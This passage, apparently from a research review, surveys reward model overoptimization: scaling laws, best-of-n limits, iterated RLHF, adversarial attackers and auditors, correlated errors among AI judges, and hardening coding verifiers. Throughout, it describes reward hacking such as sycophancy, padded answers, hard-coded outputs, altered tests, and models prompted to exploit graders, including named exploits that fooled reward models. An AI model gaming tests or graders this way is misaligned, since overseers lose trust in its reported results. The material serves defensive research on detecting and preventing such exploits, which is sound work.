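With the amount of data held fixed, β fell by roughly the same amount each time the reward model's parameters doubled, for both methods. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with size, so the whole benefit of a larger reward model came from a lower β. Because these trends are regular, developers can estimate in advance how much optimization a larger reward model will withstand.

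The effect of more data was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but α and β didn't follow clean trends. Training on the same comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while using four times as many improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would withstand the same amount of optimization, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could use held-out error to estimate how much optimization a reward model can withstand, without optimizing against it.

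Recent results with language-model judges suggest that a more accurate judge is not always a better reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write short stories, using judges that picked the better of two stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the verdict-only judges produced policies with a higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make it a worse reward. One version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

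The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning was the cause. The experiment also raises doubt about using a gold model at all. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with a verdict-only judge began with the same line. The gold judge rated that policy highly, but it was a verdict-only model from the same family as the training judges and may have missed the same flaws. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the advantage.

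Gao and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their setup measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. A policy that exploits an error shared by the proxy and the gold model will appear to be improving.

### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the preference data itself, without a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

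In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven KL penalty strengths each, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With weaker penalties, the largest models usually did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and got worse as they trained on the rest.

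Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data don't favor either of these two formulas.

The cause may differ from that in ordinary reinforcement learning. A preference dataset covers a tiny share of possible answers, and the training objective constrains only the relative probabilities of the answers it contains. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' examples, there are three possible answers, and the dataset contains two contradictory judgments about which of the first two is better and none about the third. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two answers satisfies the objective as well as one that always gives the third.

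They also tried to reduce overoptimization by adding a length correction to DPO, which tends to make answers longer because people often prefer longer ones. The correction improved length-adjusted win rates, but the rise and fall remained and may have become more pronounced. Length evidently wasn't the only source of overoptimization.

### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, which suggests that the larger policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws at a smaller divergence. The larger policy also had a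 lower divergence after the same number of steps, so it wasn't moving away from its starting point faster.

The result suggests that a margin measured on a small policy could carry over to a larger one, which is good news for hardening. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and both were 2022 models that wrote a single answer without tools, so they could only raise their scores by writing different text. Gao and colleagues say that their models weren't capable of deliberately manipulating the reward, and that their formulas may not hold for models that are. Comparing models at equal divergence also leaves out any exploit that a larger model already uses before optimization begins.

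Later experiments disagree about how model size affects overoptimization. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests, the smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was the most resistant and relied least on length. But these tests used direct alignment, where the policy is also the reward model, so a larger network is both a stronger optimizer and a better reward model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained models of the same three sizes with an objective that rewards varied outputs instead of penalizing distance from the starting policy. The middle-sized model overoptimized severely at KL levels where the smallest and largest didn't immediately collapse.

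Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked earlier when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the opposite of Rafailov's pattern. The gold rating peaked near step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy, near step 320 for a 4-billion one, and around step 460, near the end of the run, for policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. After its peak, the 4-billion policy's gold rating fell from 803 to 501 while the training judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. But the largest policy also reached the highest peak, and the early decline didn't appear with verdict-only judges. Each curve comes from a single run measured in steps, and the KL records weren't reliable enough to compare the policies at equal divergence.

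Policy size has no consistent effect in these experiments, and none of them tests agents that can run code or access the grader's files.

### Selection that levels off

All the declines described so far occurred with optimizers that did not discount high proxy scores. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show that part of best-of-n's decline comes from the algorithm itself. They prove that best-of-n starts to get worse once n passes a threshold that depends on ε², the reward model's average squared error on the starting policy's outputs. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) gives a compact form of the bound, in which the worst-case shortfall compared with a good policy grows at least as fast as √(ε²n), ignoring logarithmic factors. By that measure, halving ε allows four times as many samples for the same shortfall.

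Huang and colleagues propose a selection rule that avoids the decline by penalizing policies that make rare responses much more likely than they were at the start. If such a rule never makes any response more than 100 times as likely, an exploit that the starting policy produces once in a million outputs can appear at most once in 10,000, however many samples the system draws. Ordinary best-of-n selects the same exploit almost every time once n is large enough.

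They prove that their rule doesn't get worse as n grows past a certain point. On a set of school math problems, accuracy rose and then fell under best-of-n as n grew, but rose and leveled off under their rule.

The cost is that the rule also suppresses rare good answers. A correct solution that starts at one in a million is held back as firmly as an exploit, because the reward model can't tell them apart. Huang and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Let C be the average factor by which a good target policy makes its own responses more likely than under the starting policy. For any selection method, there are cases in which the result falls short of the target by at least

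$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale where the maximum reward is at least 1. More computation can't reduce it, but a more accurate reward model or a better starting policy can.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend ordinary best-of-n. They prove that, with a well-chosen n, it is optimal as measured by how often its answers beat the starting policy's. They also note that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the more complicated rule or needed fewer samples. But best-of-n still fails when n is too large, and choosing n well requires some measure of true quality. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a different penalty on unlikely responses, which keeps the optimality guarantee and provably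 prevents performance from declining as n grows.

Developers can also build this caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses and then trained a policy on it with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from its starting point and still performed well, while a policy trained the same way on an ordinary reward model performed poorly. There is therefore no single KL divergence at which learned rewards become unsafe.

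The guarantees for selection rules come closest here to permanent protection, but they only cover more search by the same policy. They assume that the reward model is accurate on average for that policy's outputs. If a new policy produces the exploit once in 100 outputs instead of once in a million, a rule that lets selection make an output up to 100 times more frequent no longer limits the exploit.

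### How much data each nat requires

If the reward model's error sets the ceiling, a developer will want to know how quickly more preference data raises it. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias addressed this in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, published in September 2026. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

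$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Both parts of the bound come from the model described earlier, in which rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

K limits the gain however good the data are. The starting policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so its outputs have average quality. Shifting a normal distribution upward by δ standard deviations takes δ²/2 nats of KL divergence, so K nats allow a gain of at most σ√(2K), which is 2σ for two nats and 4σ for eight.

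The number of comparisons, M, limits how much the policy can improve, however far it is allowed to move. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and if a share p of them is relevant to a given prompt, the data provide information about roughly 2pM candidates. The policy can do no better than choose the best of those. On average, the best of m normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. For 1,000 relevant candidates, this bound is 3.7σ, while the actual expected value is about 3.2σ.

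Formally, both limits follow from an inequality that holds for every positive t,

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{B}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^{2}}{2},$$

where B is K for the first limit and log(1 + 2pM) for the second. The right side is smallest at t = √(2B)/σ, which gives σ√(2B).

The useful KL budget is therefore at most about log(2pM), so each further nat requires at least e (about 2.7) times as much data. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them all. The useful budget in this construction is only about log(p√(2M)), so each further nat requires e² (about 7.4) times as much data.

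In the earlier best-of-n example, hardening moved the peak from 4 nats to 9. Moving it that far with data alone would take about 150 times as many comparisons at the optimistic rate and about 22,000 times as many in the construction. In either case, the ceiling on the gain would rise by half.

#### The experimental fit

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The researchers paired these answers and trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of the resulting comparisons. They then evaluated best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers each, or about 8 nats.

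For each proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any n and compared four formulas for how it grew with M. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted that proxy slightly better than √(log M). For the larger proxies, trained without noise, √(log M) fitted better by a statistically significant margin. These results strongly support steeply diminishing returns to data, but they are weaker evidence for the exact formula.

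The fits also leave the cost per nat largely untested, because they cover the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurs. They don't confirm the model's explanation either. Every answer in the evaluation was new to the proxy, so the proxy's gains must have come from generalization, which the model represents only through the single number p. The researchers also used the gold score to choose the best n, which a developer without a gold model can't do, and they didn't train any policies or use human labels.

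#### Whether the margin lasts

More data gives a reward model some margin, but that margin lasts only if optimization pressure stops growing. For best-of-n, each extra nat means about e times as many samples. At the optimistic rate, a developer who doubles the number of samples must also double the number of comparisons to keep all of that search useful. In the construction, four times as many comparisons are needed. A developer who never goes beyond the best of 1,000 could collect enough data once, as long as the policy stays the same, but one who keeps increasing the search must keep collecting labels, and each increase in the gain requires more of them than the last.

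The bound doesn't imply that optimizing beyond the useful budget is harmful. If the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data, the expected true reward equals the expected proxy reward, and extra optimization is merely wasted. The declines Gao and colleagues measured came from trained proxies that overestimated some outputs.

The formula may also underestimate how well hardening works, because it assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Developers who harden a judge look for outputs that fooled it and label those. If a policy produces an exploit once in a million outputs, a dataset of 300,000 random comparisons (600,000 responses) has about a 45% chance of including it. A developer who has already found the exploit can add it with a single label. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of adaptive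 data collection to future work.

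## Retraining the reward and combining several judges

Training a policy against a reward model can reveal outputs that the reward model scores too highly, so developers often work in rounds. In each round, they optimize the policy, collect preferences on its new outputs, and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would achieve if their formula for reinforcement learning held in every round.

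### What repeated retraining should achieve

The formula gives the gain in true reward as d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, each with a fresh reward model. One round covers d/k and adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so k rounds add up to

$$R_k(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The peak is again where the slope is zero:

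$$d_k^{*} = k\,e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_k^{*} = \beta d_k^{*}.$$

Each round optimizes as far as is safe against a single reward model, and the next round starts from there. Four rounds (the original reward model and three retrainings) therefore give four times the distance and peak gain of one round.

With α = 1 and β = 1/2, as in the earlier reinforcement learning example, the gain from a single reward model peaks at 1.4, at 7.4 nats. One retraining moves the peak to 30 nats and raises the gain to 2.7, slightly more than the 2.5 that came from cutting β by a third. Four rounds move the peak to 118 nats and raise the gain to 5.4. Since d grows roughly in proportion to training steps, k rounds also allow about k times as many steps before the peak.

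If each round needs the same number of labels, the gain grows in proportion to the total number of labels. With randomly chosen comparisons, it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. On this account, developers can postpone overoptimization for as long as they keep collecting labels, but retraining never makes the reward permanently safe.

The result assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Each new reward model must be as reliable around the changed policy as the first was around the original, and there must be as much left to improve. The result also assumes that distances add up, so that four moves of 2.7 take the policy 10.9 from its start. If the rounds moved the policy in unrelated directions, the total distance would be nearer 5.4, but the predicted gain would be the same because it depends only on what each round adds.

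Gao and colleagues did not test the formula, and they warn that it can hold only up to some maximum k. For a fixed distance, the extra term βd log k grows without limit as k increases, so the formula implies that splitting the same path into enough short rounds could produce an arbitrarily large gain. Retraining also does not change α, so the losses from ordinary noise in the reward model remain.

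### Four rounds in practice

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used small models to test whether repeating reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resolves overoptimization, postpones it, or produces a cycle of new forms. RLHF is the standard procedure of training a reward model on preferences and then training a policy on that reward model.

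The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model picked the better answer in each pair, in place of human raters. The researchers then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning on it.

The best design that Wolf and colleagues tried kept all the comparisons from earlier rounds and restarted the policy from its original state each time. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with every round. Beyond about 200 nats, policies trained on the first reward model fell to negative gold scores, while those trained on later ones stayed positive. But the improvements shrank after the third round, and every design still showed some overoptimization after the fourth.

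By the fourth round, the best design had four times as many comparisons as in the first round, so its advantage could come from the extra data alone. A second design trained each reward model on only the newest comparisons, so no model had more data than in the first round. It also avoided the collapse, although its gold scores were lower between about 50 and 200 nats. So labeling an optimized policy's outputs helped even without extra data per reward model.

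Gao's formula assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, and this arrangement did worst. The policy overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two. Scores improved every round when the policy was reset and the data was chosen the same way. This isn't a fair test of the formula, because the formula reaches its peak gain only if each round stops at its own peak, and here every round ran for the full 6,000 steps. The long optimization had also reduced the variety of the policy's outputs, so later rounds started with less varied outputs to improve on.

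The failure still matters for hardening, because even a sound new reward model may not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new policies worked better, but it couldn't recover the most badly overoptimized runs either. Resetting the policy avoids the problem but discards whatever it had properly learned.

Wolf and colleagues describe a natural end point for repeated retraining, a reward model that stays the same when developers optimize a policy against it and retrain it on the results. Retraining has been proven to converge on such a model under certain conditions, one of which is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because if an exploit and an honest answer score almost the same, a tiny change in the reward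 can switch the policy from one to the other.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a guarantee for their method of repairing hand-written rewards in a much simpler setting, where the environment has a limited number of states and the true return is a weighted sum of known features. In that setting, a variant of the method with extra exploration has a total shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. Repeated repair can therefore succeed completely when developers know every feature that might matter and only have the weights wrong, but nobody has such a list of features for helpful conversation or good software.

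### Training an attacker

A policy in ordinary training finds exploits as a by-product. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Adv-RM, a method that instead trains a language model to look for them.

The attacker needs some way to recognize a bad answer that scores well, without asking a person. Bukharin and colleagues use a second reward model for this. If R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ the second one, the attacker earns

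$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

for any answer y that R₁ scores above the average ordinary answer to the prompt x. Any other answer earns less. With λ = 10, one of the values they tried, an honest answer that scores 1 on both models earns −9. A page of nonsense that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 21. Reinforcement learning then pushes the attacker toward text that the first model likes and the second strongly dislikes.

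The researchers keep only the answers on which the two models disagree far more than on ordinary answers. They pair each with an ordinary answer of above-average score, label the ordinary one as better, and add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data. Then they train a new reward model from scratch and attack it.

Disagreement among judges is a usable label only at the extremes. In a test with a gold model, it barely correlated with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation among the attacker's answers (−0.70). The researchers therefore doubt the value of penalizing disagreement throughout a policy's training.

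The attack was very effective against unhardened models. Bukharin and colleagues tried it on three leading public reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, using an attacker that began as an 8-billion-parameter model. Human annotators judged about 50 answer pairs for each reward model and agreed that it had preferred the worse answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. The rate was only 18% to 24% for ordinary policies trained for three times the optimal number of steps. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion one to gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion one to answers without punctuation.

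The hardened reward models had 8 billion parameters. After two rounds of hardening, the attack no longer worked. In tests on real preference data, ordinary policies could train on the hardened models for two to three times as many steps before quality stopped improving. In tests with a gold model, the best quality that a policy reached rose only slightly, so hardening mostly extended the useful training time. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as conventional RLHF.

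#### What the failed attack means

The result after two rounds shows only that one attacker, using one search method, stopped finding exploits. Flaws that both reward models share could remain, because the attacker's reward steers it away from them. If a bad answer fools both models and scores 3 on each, the attacker receives 3 − 30 = −27, less than it receives for the honest answer in the example above. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such flaws.

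For the hardened models, they report results only against their own attack and ordinary reinforcement learning. They also ran two older attacks, one that swaps in synonyms and one that rewrites text in another style, but report those results only for unhardened models. A larger attacking model, or one that started from a list of known exploits, would have been a better test of whether the margin holds against a more capable or better-informed attacker. The test was also small enough that, even if every attack on its 128 prompts had failed, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

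With more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs, the resulting policies got worse. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to the examples being too similar.

### Training attacker and detector together

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate detector, the auditor. This small network reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a high-scoring answer is genuine. Its opponent, the hacker, is a language model that receives the ordinary reward plus a term that rises with A.

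The two train in alternation. At first the auditor updates once for every five updates of the hacker. Later it updates only when the hacker is getting past it, and it keeps practicing on a store of older exploits so that it doesn't forget them. When this stage ends, the researchers freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

$$R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma},$$

with γ set to 2 or 3. In a test on high-scoring answers, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits an average of 0.21. At those values and γ = 2, a genuine answer keeps 79% of its reward and an exploit keeps 4%. The reward model's own scores for the two groups were almost identical, at 0.91 and 0.89, so its activations held information about exploitation that its score left out.

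Beigi and colleagues compared several defenses on tasks with a known temptation. In one, the model could agree with a user who was wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. In another it could pad its answers. In the third it could game a coding task by hard-coding outputs or altering the tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Gamed coding tasks |
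|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Adv-RM row partly answers the question the original paper left open. Ordinary training against a reward model hardened this way still produced gaming in more than a third of coding tasks. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the two reward models in Adv-RM had learned the same biases from their training data, so they never disagreed about these exploits. This result warrants some caution because Adv-RM was a baseline run by researchers proposing a rival method.

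Beigi and colleagues' explanation for why the auditor outperforms the retrained reward model is less convincing. They describe retraining as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and the auditor as continuous protection. But the reward model and the auditor are both frozen while the policy trains, so their product is also a fixed reward. It may have fewer loopholes, but nothing in its design stops a policy from finding those that remain. They argue that the frozen auditor is safe because ordinary training is milder than the hacker's attack, but they don't report training a fresh hacker against the finished auditor, which would test this directly.

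The coding results give some reason for doubt. On high-scoring coding answers, the auditor misclassified about 5% of each group, but the policy trained with it gamed 18.4% of tasks, almost five times the starting rate. We would expect this if training concentrates on the exploits the auditor misses, although the two figures come from different measurements.

Auditors also protected less well against exploits they weren't trained on. An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 tokens to 178, but it lowered gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%. One trained on coding lowered gaming to 19.6%. Doubling the hacker's incentive to evade the auditor reduced gaming slightly, to 17.5%, but helpfulness fell from 78.6 to 73.9.

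### Several judges at once

Using several judges protects less when their errors overlap, and even a small overlap makes a large difference. Suppose three judges each accept 5% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer only 0.0125% of the time. If each still accepts 5%, but 1% of wrong answers contain a flaw that all three miss, then all three accept about 1% of wrong answers, roughly eighty times as many.

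Optimization makes the difference larger. In the second case, more than 99% of the wrong answers that earn reward contain the shared flaw, so it is almost the only error that training reinforces. If the policy learns to put the flaw in half of its wrong answers, the three checks accept half of them. Lyu and colleagues hypothesize that exploitation begins after a fixed number of rewarded exploits. If so, going from one check to three would delay it by a factor of 400 with independent errors, but only by a factor of five with the shared flaw. A fourth check adds almost nothing unless it catches that flaw.

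Extra checks also reject more good work. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of correct answers, independently of one another, together they reject about 14%.

When judges give scores instead of verdicts, developers need a rule for combining them. Suppose an exploit scores 10 on one of five reward models and 0 on the other four. The average is 2, so the exploit still gets some reward. Taking the lowest score gives 0, and subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives −2. If the exploit scores 10 on all five, all three rules give 10. The last two rules are more cautious, but they only protect against a flaw in one reward model, not a flaw that all the models share.

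#### Groups of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) proposed combining the scores of several reward models with cautious rules, such as taking the lowest score. Wolf and colleagues call the approach promising but note that plain averaging brought little improvement. In their own experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the newest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, taking the lowest score came close to the best design by the fourth round.

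In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that optimizing a policy for one reward model didn't raise its score on another trained on the same data, which means that much of the apparent gain came from quirks of a single model. An ensemble of reward models can cancel such quirks. Ensembles worked better when their members had gone through separate pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, than when they differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Both kinds beat a single reward model but still allowed some reward hacking, because some exploits worked on every member.

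#### Shared errors among language-model judges

Judges from different companies might seem to have more independent errors, but recent measurements show that they overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

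$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

For nine judges it gives 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the vote. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. Kohli deliberately included many questions that people disagree on, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the nine judges were also equivalent to about two independent ones on a standard test for reward models.

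Better judges may share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for a group of five weaker open models. By the formula above, the three are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

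If a developer requires two such judges to agree, and each prefers the worse answer 8% of the time, both will prefer it 0.64% of the time if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, both will prefer it about 4.8% of the time. The second judge then removes only 40% of the first one's mistakes instead of 92%.

Mixing judges of different strength reduced the overlap in their errors. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open models. A mixed group of eleven judges was equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, against 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. A weak judge that makes different errors may therefore be more useful for vetoing exploits than for voting on quality. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, adding a second copy of the same judge, trained with a different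 random seed, added the equivalent of only 0.11 independent judges, which is consistent with what Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward models.

Both measurements used fixed sets of examples, with no policy being optimized against the judges. The correlation describes ordinary mistakes, and it can be low even when the judges share a rare flaw that a policy would eventually find. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors become concentrated in a small subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. They recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted answers before choosing how to combine their votes. That would catch shared flaws that are already common, but it would be unlikely to catch one that appears in one output per million.

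Shared errors also weaken the outside check that developers use to detect exploitation. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 70-billion-parameter reward model, human annotators confirmed 83% of the attacks they reviewed. Llama 405B, a much larger language model acting as judge, confirmed only 24%, partly because it had to prefer the same answer regardless of the order in which the two answers appeared. A developer who relied on that judge would have concluded that the reward model was far more robust than it was.

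## Hardened test suites and sandboxes against stronger agents

For programming tasks, developers usually rely on test suites and sandboxes instead of learned judges. These checks can be exact, but they are written task by task, and many contain loopholes. Zeng and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, without showing them the verifier's code. The models found working exploits for 409 tasks (22%). On Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits for 47 of 89 tasks. One task had three unrelated exploits, so fixing only one would not have secured it.

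In October 2026, the same researchers published the most direct test so far of whether developers can harden such verifiers in advance. They used a weaker model to find and repair loopholes, then measured how often stronger models could still cheat.

### Moving the grader out of reach

In many benchmarks, the tests run in the agent's own workspace. Zeng and colleagues start by moving the tests to a clean sandbox and allowing in only files on a fixed list, called the output specification. To create the first list, their software runs a known correct solution in a disposable container and records which files changed. This list is deliberately broad and often includes the whole working directory, but later repairs can narrow it.

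Isolation prevents the agent from changing the grader's surroundings, but the grader must still read or run the agent's files. If those files include a test file or a software library, the agent's version enters the clean sandbox. Isolation also doesn't fix a weak check. If a test only checks that a report has the right headings, a made-up report with those headings will pass even in a clean sandbox.

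### Attack and repair in rounds

After isolation, each task goes through up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. In each round, an attacking model gets three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task. It can read but not edit the verifier's source code and the output specification. A judge model then separates real exploits from honest solutions. If the attacker has found an exploit, a fixing model studies it and proposes a change to the verifier, the output specification or the agent's workspace.

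A repair takes effect only if it passes three gates. In patch review, a model compares the old and new verifiers and blocks changes that weaken real checks, hide the tests or alter what counts as finishing the task. In replay, every stored legitimate solution must still pass. In the fresh blind solve, a model that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier must complete the task under the new rules. Its solution then joins the stored ones. If a repair fails any gate, the fixing model receives the reasons and tries again.

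Attacks in the next round target the repaired verifier. The loop ends early if the verifier has been repaired at least once, all three new attacks fail, and no earlier attempt on the same version earned full reward. Recorded model costs were about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task, excluding some calls that the researchers didn't meter.

### Results on Terminal Bench

GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker member of the GPT-5.6 family, did the hardening on Terminal Bench. Three stronger models then attacked 102 hardened tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. An attack counted only if it earned full reward and GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, confirmed that it was an exploit. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as percentages of 306 attempts:

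| Rounds of repair | Legitimate solves | Attacks without hints | Attacks with published exploits | Attacks with source visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original verifier | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| 0 (isolation only) | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| 2 | 92.8 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 91.5 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 |
| 15 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Hardening cut the success rate of attackers without hints from 69.9% to 12.1%, but attackers who could read the verifier's source still succeeded 63.1% of the time. After hardening, the other two models also succeeded more often with the source than without hints, GPT-5.6-Sol at 49.3% versus 7.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 40.2% versus 8.2%. Much of the protection therefore depends on the attacker not knowing how the verifier works.

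Later rounds of repair helped much less than the first two. With the source visible, Opus 5's success rate fell by almost 10 percentage points per round in the first two rounds, about 1.3 in the next three, 1.2 in rounds 6 to 10, and 0.8 in the last five. At that last rate, reaching zero would take another 80 rounds, and the rate would probably not hold. Once Luna has failed to break a task and the loop has stopped, more rounds can't improve that task unless the attacker also improves. The last few drops are also small enough to be partly chance. Successful attacks fell from 205 to 193 of 306 between rounds 10 and 15. The drop from 235 to 193 since round 2 is less likely to be chance.

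The protection was also uneven across tasks, which the average doesn't show. With the source visible, Opus 5 broke 71.6% of the hardened tasks at least once in three attempts, and about 88% of its attempts on those tasks succeeded. Repair seems to have either stopped this attacker on a given task or made little difference. For training, the share of breakable tasks may matter more than the average success rate, because a policy attempts the same task many times and training reinforces whatever works.

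### Structural repairs and repairs to single checks

Isolation alone cut the success rate of attacks with published exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%. Those exploits tampered with programs that the grader would later run, and the clean sandbox has its own copies. Under isolation, attackers without these exploits as hints succeeded more often, at 30.1%. When Zeng and colleagues instead ran all 15 rounds of patches without isolation, attacks with published exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time.

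The effect was even clearer on KernelBench, a benchmark that rewards agents for writing faster programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Its verifier has to run the agent's code to time it, so the researchers also moved the timing into a separate process. Without hints, GPT-5.6-Sol had succeeded in 85.5% of its attacks on 53 tasks, but all 159 of its attempts failed after isolation.

Attackers with the source were much less affected. The following table gives Opus 5's success rates on Terminal Bench, KernelBench and SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks from which the researchers used 155:

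| Benchmark | Attacker's information | Original | Isolation only | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | No hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Terminal Bench | Source visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench | No hints | 93.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| KernelBench | Source visible | 98.1% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| SETA | No hints | 90.1% | 62.8% | 35.1% |
| SETA | Source visible | 98.9% | 95.1% | 74.2% |

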